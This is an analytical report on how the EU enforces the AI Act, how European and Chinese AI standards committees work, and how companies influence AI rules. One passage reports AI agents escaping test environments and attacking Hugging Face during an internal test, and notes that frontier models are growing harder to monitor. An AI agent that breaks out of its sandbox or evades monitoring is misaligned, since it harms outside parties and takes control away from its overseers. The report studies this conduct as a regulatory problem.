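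Companies complained that the code went too far. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in Europe. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. When the final text appeared, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act.

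Complaints from both sides do not show that the experts got the balance right, because companies can gain a good deal from lobbying and still dislike the result. External evaluation stayed in the code, which is modest evidence that industry did not get everything it wanted, but it is only one provision.

### Who signed

The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

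Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. The AI Office can check signatories against a text that both sides accept, but with Meta it must first decide whether a different approach is as good as the code, which takes more expertise and staff time. Signatories also discuss how to apply the code in the Signatory Taskforce, a standing forum that the AI Office chairs. The forum should help settle ambiguities quickly, but it also gives the companies a regular chance to influence how the AI Office interprets the rules after the experts who wrote them have finished their work.

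### What the AI Office knows

In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official told Soares (2026) that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Of these, 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, said about 35 people worked on enforcement.

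The Commission later sent its safety questions to about ten companies. Even if the whole safety team supervised only these companies, there would be fewer than four people per company. The Commission has proposed hiring another 38 enforcement staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them joined the two teams above, the total would be 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so one would expect its figure to be high.

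The AI Office can draw on the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that first met in the summer of 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Under the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. Members must be independent of AI developers, which protects the panel from pressure from those companies but excludes the people who currently know most about the newest models.

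The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would advise the AI Office on matters including model testing and evaluation. The Commission has also sought practical help from outside, inviting bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical assistance with safety testing.

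The AI Office also launched a tool that lets people who work with a developer report possible violations confidentially. These reports could give the office knowledge that it couldn't get by hiring more staff. An OpenAI employee who worries that talking to an evaluator would break company rules can now go to a public authority, although a tip is only useful if someone there has the time and skill to follow it up.

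The AI Office's access to unreleased or restricted models looks weaker than AISI's at its best. In May 2026, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available to the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). They could only ask, because the Commission's powers hadn't yet come into force. Those powers were in force by September, when Anthropic apparently launched Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. A legal power to request a model doesn't help much with advance testing if the developer can launch it elsewhere first.

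### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not change these powers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher amount for companies with a turnover above €500 million, including the largest developers.

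The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. A small office that relies on companies to explain their models has good reason to keep them cooperative. Touzet worried that the Commission would be too lenient. SaferAI and other organisations had urged it to use its powers with resolve, and she expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The Commission also faced pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

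The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports what Virkkunen wanted to know about safety:

- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
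- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

A second set of requests concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen later said that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about 20. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms.

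The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and it is not entirely clear how binding they are. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* treats requests to model developers as legally binding, with fines for ignoring them. Euractiv agrees that companies must answer, but says the Commission can fine a company that doesn't respond only after sending it a second request. The companies that received safety questions answered them, so nobody has had to settle the point.

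Along with the questions, the Commission sent guidance on how companies should carry out an external evaluation. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen says models are now so advanced that assessing them takes a very high level of talent and expertise, and enough time. With this guidance, the AI Office goes beyond judging what developers propose and tells them what a good test looks like. It can do that without knowing how a model works inside, because AISI, METR and others have published a good deal about what makes an evaluation informative.

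### What the Commission learned from the newspapers

The attack on Hugging Face came less than three weeks before the Commission gained its powers. Developers have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But on 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, because the individual reports hadn't given it an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

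Any system of self-reporting, public or private, has the problem that a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the AI Office has no monitors inside the company. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's new questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI had the same worry. The answers may involve model architecture, which companies are reluctant to show to evaluators, but the Commission can back its questions with the threat of a fine.

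The EU would still need people who can tell whether developers' answers are true, as The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued in an open letter to EU leaders in November. Because the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, the three organisations want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, evaluation results and the computing power used in training. The AI Office could start by using its existing power to request access to a model and repeating some of the developer's tests. The enforcement steps reported up to early December were all requests for information.

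According to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month over incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments.

A case would face a legal difficulty as well as a technical one. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in these incidents. The Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover what a company does with a model before selling it. The Commission could reply that a developer can't assess a model's risks properly if its tests are out of control, and the safety chapter, which OpenAI signed, treats evaluation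 as part of a model's whole life. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, the AI Office would have little authority over a new model when it is most dangerous to the people testing it and outsiders know least about it.

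## Technical standards committees in Europe and China

The code of practice spells out the AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable models. The Act also covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls part of a power grid, but leaves most of the detail for these systems to technical standards, which private standards bodies write with a good deal of help from companies. China also has a standards committee for AI, but it has written a very different kind of rule.

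### How a standard turns a duty into steps

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of robustness, which means roughly that it keeps working when its inputs are faulty or unexpected. A company can't test for an "appropriate level" without knowing what to measure, how to measure it and which records to keep. An inspector who suspects that the company has done too little needs to know the same things.

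A harmonised standard should supply this information. The European Commission requests the standard, a recognised standards body drafts it, and the Commission checks the draft and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to comply with the duty it covers, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. As with the code of practice, companies that comply in some other way have to prove it themselves, so most will probably follow the standard.

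The European committee hasn't finished its work on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body, gives January 2027 as the date of a draft on accuracy and robustness. The draft on risk management is further along, and it shows the method. Article 9 of the Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until what remains is "acceptable". Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to do roughly the following:

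1. Set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
2. Describe what the software is for and how customers might misuse it, for instance by rejecting everyone below a certain score unread.
3. Identify the hazards and trace how each could harm someone. If the training data included few female engineers, the software might score them too low, and a qualified woman might lose a job.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the result with the criteria.
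5. Test the software according to a written plan.
6. Reduce the risks, following an order of preference among types of measure, and check that the measures work.
7. Judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable, individually and together.
8. Collect information after the sale and act on it.

The requirements take up about 30 pages, so an inspector has plenty to check. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the company in this example would decide for itself how many qualified women its software may wrongly reject.

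### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies from 34 countries, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021. Experts join through a national body, which charges a membership fee, and a company with offices in several countries can join several. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that experts typically cover their own costs, which is easier for those with a large employer. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups receive EU grants but have no vote. The European Trade Union Confederation gets about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI.

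Experts in working groups draft the text by consensus, speaking for themselves or their employers. The finished draft goes out for public comment, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. Each body agrees on its position beforehand in its own committee, and its delegates must keep to it.

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people on JTC 21, mostly through LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Academia and think tanks accounted for 16%, and civil society for 9%. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 at the time and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300.

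In a newer count, by contrast, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission. The count comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group led by the trade union confederation sent to members in March 2025. The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. Company employees are 54 of the 143 people (38%) on Corporate Europe Observatory's list, so counting the consultants as independents would turn its corporate majority into a minority. Outsiders can't check this, because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform. Consultants also don't have to reveal their clients.

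Neither count shows who writes the text. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write. The companies' interests also differ. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms, in fields as different as telecoms and medical devices, and those firms won't always agree with Microsoft.

### The case for practitioners

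The Commission argues that only people with technical and industry experience can turn a legal duty into a specification. It rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules because they would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems. The argument is persuasive for questions such as how to test software under realistic conditions. Specialists also seem hard to find. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts, published an advertisement, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, for people to help write those parts of the text.

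Defenders of the system can also point to the national votes, which prevent a company from winning just by sending many employees to a working group. But industry is strong in the national committees too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French committee, while civil society held 4%. On the British committee, two of 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations.

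Secrecy makes the committee harder to defend. Its membership list doesn't record employers, and its minutes aren't public. After Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, the Commission replied that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright in their standards and sell them. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important issues remained, including public access to the minutes and the committee's composition. Her inquiry was still open in October. Engineers may speak more frankly in private, which is some reason to keep the minutes confidential, but publishing a list of members' employers would do the committee very little harm.

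### ISO/IEC 42001 and the missed deadlines

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. Large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, for the Act's duty on quality management, and that dispute alone took more than a year.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes and sets no level of safety for its products, so a company could follow it carefully and still sell a dangerous system. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, partly because it addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 went through it line by line and wrote its own standard, EN 18286.

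Other drafts were late too. The draft on logging, the records a system keeps of its own operation, was due in February 2025 but went out for public comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. The draft on cybersecurity was more than eight months late.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on any of these drafts that did well at the comment stage, and to address the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time by dropping the national votes, one of the main checks on companies in the working groups. JTC 21 doesn't seem to have used the shortcut for EN 18286, since the iTeh standards catalogue records a formal vote that closed in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard took effect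 on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. It appears to be the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, almost three and a half years after the Commission's request.

Most high-risk duties were supposed to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The standards committee's lateness contributed to this postponement of a law that elected legislators had already passed. If lawmakers had let the duties begin on time, companies and inspectors would have had little more than words like "appropriate" to work with. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of causing delay on purpose, which is hard to prove. Smaller companies lose from delay because they need the standards to know what to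 do.

### China's tests

TC260, the cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China, issued a first draft of its requirements for generative AI in October 2023 and the final version on 29 February 2024. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting terrorism or pornography;
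- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy;
- two failures in sensitive services such as medical information, where answers may be grossly inaccurate or useless.

A company builds its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the risks.

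Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the right requests. The company draws at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a company can't pass by blocking every political topic.

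A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the risks, question banks and pass rates from the 2024 text, though the refusal rates now appear in an appendix marked "for reference". It also lets each company decide how many times a user can enter illegal material before the company must act, for example by suspending the service. The 2024 text set that limit at three such entries in a row or five in a day.

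The Standardization Administration of China classes GB/T 45654 as recommended, not mandatory, but the state's filing process gives its requirements much of their force. Under the 2024 text, companies submit a safety assessment report when they file a service with the authorities. They may hire an outside agency to do the assessment or do it themselves, in which case the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. A company that builds its service on another company's model may use only a model already on file. A company may report that it hasn't met a requirement if it explains why, so officials still have to decide which unmet requirements to accept.

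The 2024 text names 35 drafting organisations, of which 17 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. The 2025 standard names 41, of which 23 (56%) are companies, with DeepSeek among the new names. That share is almost the same as the one Corporate Europe Observatory found in Europe, although the European figure counts people rather than organisations. The other Chinese drafters were state bodies and universities, and state bodies come first on both lists.

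### What a 90% pass rate shows

In the Chinese test, the company writes the questions, and the text doesn't specify how hard they should be. A model that passes 90% of hard questions might be safer than one that passes 99% of easy ones. This is a bigger problem than chance, since a sample of 1,000 answers measures a model's pass rate to within about two percentage points.

A model can also pass on average while failing every question about one risk. Suppose a company's main bank has exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on the promotion of terrorism, and the model answers all 50 badly. Those questions are 2.5% of the bank, so if the model answers the rest well, it will score about 97.5%. In the refusal test, the minimum is 20 questions out of 500, or 4%, so if the model answers all 20 and refuses the rest, it will score about 96%. Both scores are high enough to pass. A separate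 pass rate for each risk would fix this, but it would require larger samples.

A company could fail this test, though, and an official could repeat it. The European risk management draft sets no comparable pass rate for an inspector to check, because it covers products as different as hiring software and medical devices, and no single rate would suit them all. The Chinese committee had an easier task because it dealt only with services that generate content.

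### Comparing the two committees

TC260 needed less than five months to turn a public draft into a text that companies could use. The Chinese state had already decided much of what counts as unacceptable content, and the committee didn't have to persuade 34 national bodies. It could also publish a technical document first and make it a national standard later. JTC 21 had to work out what a standard for fundamental rights would look like, which European standards bodies had never done for a product law.

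China's TC260 is more open than Europe's JTC 21 about who drafts its texts. It names the organisations and individuals involved, and the texts are free to read, while JTC 21 withholds its members' affiliations. But no trade union or campaign group appears on the Chinese lists. In Europe, both take part in the working groups, and Corporate Europe Observatory could investigate JTC 21 and take its complaint to an ombudsman.

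Neither committee has written a test for the dangers that frontier developers worry about most. The 2024 Chinese text requires companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help to create biological weapons, but it includes no question bank or pass rate for these risks. The main text of the 2025 standard omits this passage. JTC 21 writes standards for high-risk uses, so they won't specify how well a developer's classifier for biology requests has to work.

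### Can a committee decide what risk is acceptable?

Standards committees have long set limits on risk, such as how easily a toy may catch fire. People agree that burns are bad, and a laboratory can measure how fast a material burns. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standardisation for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that bias is different because a company can take every prescribed step to detect and correct it and "the harm may still be there".

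Value judgements can also be easy to miss in technical language. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, the international definition of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. Nobody challenged it until it reached JTC 21, where the text had to support a law. Anyone who thinks of definitions as a job for engineers would probably have missed the problem. This is a good reason to include trade unions and consumer groups in the discussions, even if they can't write a test.

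*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* accepts that societies sometimes delegate decisions to experts, as they do with central banks, but objects to delegating them to closed bodies that companies dominate. Politicians also usually set a central bank's goal, such as low inflation. The AI Act gives JTC 21 only the requirement that risks be "acceptable", and the draft standard on risk management lets the company selling the product decide what that means. For most high-risk systems, the same company also assesses whether it has complied.

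JTC 21 was probably right not to choose the levels, since it has no mandate from the people who would bear the risk. But someone other than the seller could choose at least some of them. For hiring software, after a public debate about what is fair, legislators or a regulator could set the largest permitted difference in error rates between men and women, and the committee could then specify how to measure it. TC260 made the same kind of decision when it chose 90%, but it published the number without explaining why one bad answer in ten is acceptable.

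## Company influence on AI rules and the problem of regulatory capture

Company employees commented on the European code of practice and sit on the standards committees in Europe and China. An engineer who explains how a filter works gives a committee knowledge it needs. If the same engineer persuades the committee to adopt a weaker test than the public would want, that is a step towards regulatory capture. Both can happen in one meeting, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether companies have captured a rule.

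### How capture works

The economist George Stigler described capture in 1971 as a trade. An industry wants things only the state can provide, such as subsidies or licensing rules that keep newcomers out, and politicians want the votes and campaign money an industry can supply. The public pays, but each person loses too little to fight it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

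The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who threatened it. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firm later helped to form a super PAC, a fund for political spending, with pledges of tens of millions of dollars. The money is on record, but neither paper shows that a politician changed a vote in return, so an exchange of money for votes is only suspected.

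Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described a different mechanism in 2010 and called it information capture. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can send so much technical material that officials can't assess it all and other groups can't afford to answer it.

There is little evidence that AI companies overwhelm regulators with information. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned the many industry comments on the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but nobody has shown that these comments overwhelmed the agency's staff. AI companies seem more likely to share too little. OpenAI, for example, published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

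Capture can also come from shared outlook and careers. James Kwak argued in 2013 that financial regulators favour people they identify with, know socially or look up to. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper that models markets for AI regulation, points out that people qualified to work for a regulator are often also qualified to work in the industry. Regulators and companies may then share blind spots about risk without anyone intending it.

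Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped found the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. His job change and lobbying are documented, but his effect on the law is not. Mistral has since signed the code of practice. A shared outlook between officials and companies is even harder to document. Schmidt's remark that nobody in government could get this right might contribute to such an outlook, since an official who believed him would defer to companies even on questions she understood as well as they did.

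### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on preventing regulatory capture, set a demanding test for anyone who alleges it. They must say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. They must then show that the rule moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused much of that change.

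The AI Act's treatment of open-source software shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. Yew and Judge (2025) recount in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google commented on an early draft that open-source software should be outside the law's scope. The final Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or its transparency duties. Google largely got what it asked for, but it is only suspected that its request made the difference. Many academics and small developers also benefit from the exemption, and lawmakers might have granted it without hearing from Google. Whether the public lost anything is a matter of opinion.

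Birhane and colleagues take a broader view of the evidence. They sorted the tactics that enable capture into 27 types, searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. They want the public and policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. But their study describes tactics, as they acknowledge, and doesn't measure how much capture occurs. A report that a company lobbied or stretched the meaning of a law is a reason to look for capture, but it is far from enough to pass Carpenter and Moss's test.

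### What experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, including one group interview, in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Each interviewee saw a table of ways companies might influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

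| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or supply the researchers who inform policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill or success | 7 |
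| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Offer money, invitations or prestige | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of official or standards bodies | 1 |

Five other channels, including the movement of staff between government and industry, came up in three to six interviews each.

Agenda-setting can be subtle. Several experts thought that companies influence later laws by publishing their own safety frameworks first, because officials then start from the companies' ideas. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics, in which a critic who accepts the army's terms has more or less lost already.

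Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but they were worried about high levels of company influence, and the majority feared it would lead to weak rules or none. This differs from Stigler's classic case, in which established firms want strict rules that keep others out. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening.

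These interviews can't measure how much influence companies have. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, which shows that experts consider it important, but a widely noticed channel may have little effect, and a private threat could decide a law without any of the interviewees hearing about it. The table of channels may also have prompted some answers. The sample wasn't random, and nobody could observe what policy would have looked like without the companies. The interviewees also disagreed about what policy should achieve. Between them they named 14 goals, and preventing harm was the only one that most of them mentioned.

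### Who gives regulators evidence

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten American federal agencies. Removing duplicates, mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664. Businesses were the largest group of commenters.

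The researchers used a language model to find the sources cited in each comment, and checked its results against 101 documents they had marked up by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, then compared commenters statistically, adjusting for comment length.

Companies supplied less evidence than any other kind of organisation, although one might expect them to supply the most if Wagner's mechanism were at work. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nine or ten for a comment from a university or a civil society group. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses themselves, so companies may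 leave some of the formal argument to them.

Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, made about 55% of these citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

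Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. That seems right for formal evidence, but Wagner was worried about sheer volume, and an analysis that adjusts for length can't show whether companies overwhelm an agency with the amount they submit. A company's most influential evidence may also need no citation. For example, a developer that says a test would delay its releases by three months is drawing on knowledge that nobody else has.

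The study also doesn't measure whether any citation changed a regulator's mind. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found businesses in other industries had disproportionate influence on final rules. If that holds for AI, businesses may be persuading agencies without much published evidence.

### Does dependence on company expertise produce capture?

The argument that it does has five premises:

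1. Officials need technical knowledge to write and enforce AI rules.
2. They can get much of it only from the companies.
3. Companies choose what to share according to their own interests.
4. Officials can't tell when the information is slanted.
5. Slanted information leads to rules that favour companies over the public.

Officials need technical knowledge to specify a test, but they need much less of it to decide how much risk is acceptable or who should pay when a safeguard fails. Companies gain part of their advantage by turning these political questions into technical ones, and officials can refuse to allow this.

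Public bodies vary in how much they depend on AI companies for expertise and information. The British and American institutes hired their own experts and found flaws that developers had missed, and Tran and colleagues show that universities and civil society groups are willing to supply research. Sometimes officials choose to depend on industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, although the senators could have invited others. But only companies have records of the models they use internally, and METR needed Anthropic's permission to study how fast the company's AI development was accelerating.

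OpenAI and Anthropic have both redacted outside reports about themselves, which is good evidence that companies share information selectively. However, companies don't all want the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic published weaknesses in each other's models, and an official who hears from several competitors can compare their claims. That is harder when a trade association speaks for all of them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees called apparent industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence".

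Whether officials can spot a slant in what companies tell them depends mostly on their staff. OpenAI's engineers dismissed flaws in ChatGPT Agent that CAISI's staff later showed were dangerous. The European Commission, with a small safety team, learned of some AI incidents from the press.

The last premise has the least support. Officials know that companies have interests and can discount what they say. Alexander Love, cited by Tran and colleagues, studied 854 federal rules and found that agencies changed nothing in the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. In Europe, outside evaluation stayed in the code of practice despite heavy lobbying.

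Regulators' dependence on companies therefore makes capture more likely but not certain, and the danger is greatest where only the company can see the evidence. This is a reason to reduce the dependence, but a poor reason to leave safeguards to the companies. A company that writes its own rules has no need to capture a regulator, and the interviewees listed self-regulation among the outcomes they feared.

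### Do companies use safety to block competitors?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

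Sacks's accusation is a version of Stigler's theory. The exemption counts against the accusation, because a law that doesn't apply to small companies is a poor way to keep them out of the market. The cost of training a model probably keeps out more of them than paperwork could. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that talk of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars.

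Other rules could hurt smaller companies more. Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, covers more companies as technology advances. A rule aimed at today's leaders may apply in a few years to firms that can't afford to comply. Ball would partly avoid this problem by regulating the largest developers as companies instead of regulating particular models.

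A more modest version of the accusation is easier to believe. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its costs hardly change while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic would benefit in this way from any law modelled on its safety framework. But if the framework is good, the public benefits too, and under Carpenter and Moss's test, regulation counts as capture only if the public loses. Sacks would have to show that the safety benefits of the rules Anthropic supports are smaller than the costs to everyone else.

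### Do companies use safety to avoid regulation?

Yew and Judge make nearly the opposite accusation, that companies use safety techniques to steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards.

Their best example is the testing of AI models. In their own safety frameworks, companies treat tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, but when governments propose laws, companies say the science of testing is too young to base a law on. In 2024 Amodei wrote of California's proposed safety bill, SB 1047, that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar argument to the federal government in 2023. More research then becomes the priority, companies help fund it, and the results make their voluntary frameworks look more scientific.

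The two claims are easier to reconcile than Yew and Judge suggest. A test can be good enough to guide a company that can replace it next month, but too unreliable to write into a statute that may last for years. Anthropic's difficulties with its own thresholds make this more plausible. But a law can require companies to test and publish the results without specifying the test, so the immaturity of the science is a reason to avoid detailed rules, not all rules. According to AI Now Institute, SB 1047 would have required documentation and review from the largest companies. Much of the industry still fought it hard, and California's governor vetoed it.

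Yew and Judge document what companies said, but they don't show that these statements led a legislature to drop a rule. They also don't claim that the safety techniques are ineffective or that companies adopt them only for show.

Anthropic's record fits both accusations to some extent. It pressed for changes to a demanding bill in 2024 and supported a lighter one in 2025. A company might do that to protect its position or because it sincerely preferred flexible rules. It would show its sincerity better by supporting an enforceable rule that required it to do something expensive that it wasn't already doing.

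### Would a central regulator make things worse?

Ball opposes having a single government regulator design AI safeguards. He argues that AI companies might capture the regulator, as might other groups that feel threatened by AI. A profession that fears replacement, for example, could press it to block useful products in the name of safety. Officials could also misuse their power. Ball doubts that technology companies often lobby for rules to keep out competitors, so he doesn't share Sacks's main worry.

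A regulator with a licensing power would give governments another tool they could misuse. In 2026 the White House was deciding who could have new models even though there was no central AI regulator, and many security specialists thought its June order against Anthropic was unjustified. But the order also shows that refusing to create a regulator doesn't stop officials from intervening. A regulator with published criteria, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal might have restrained them.

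Ball instead proposes competing private bodies supervised by the government. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which favours a similar system, concedes that private regulators could help their paying clients cheat on the government's goals. It also argues that having several regulators would give the government several sources of information, making it less dependent on any one company.

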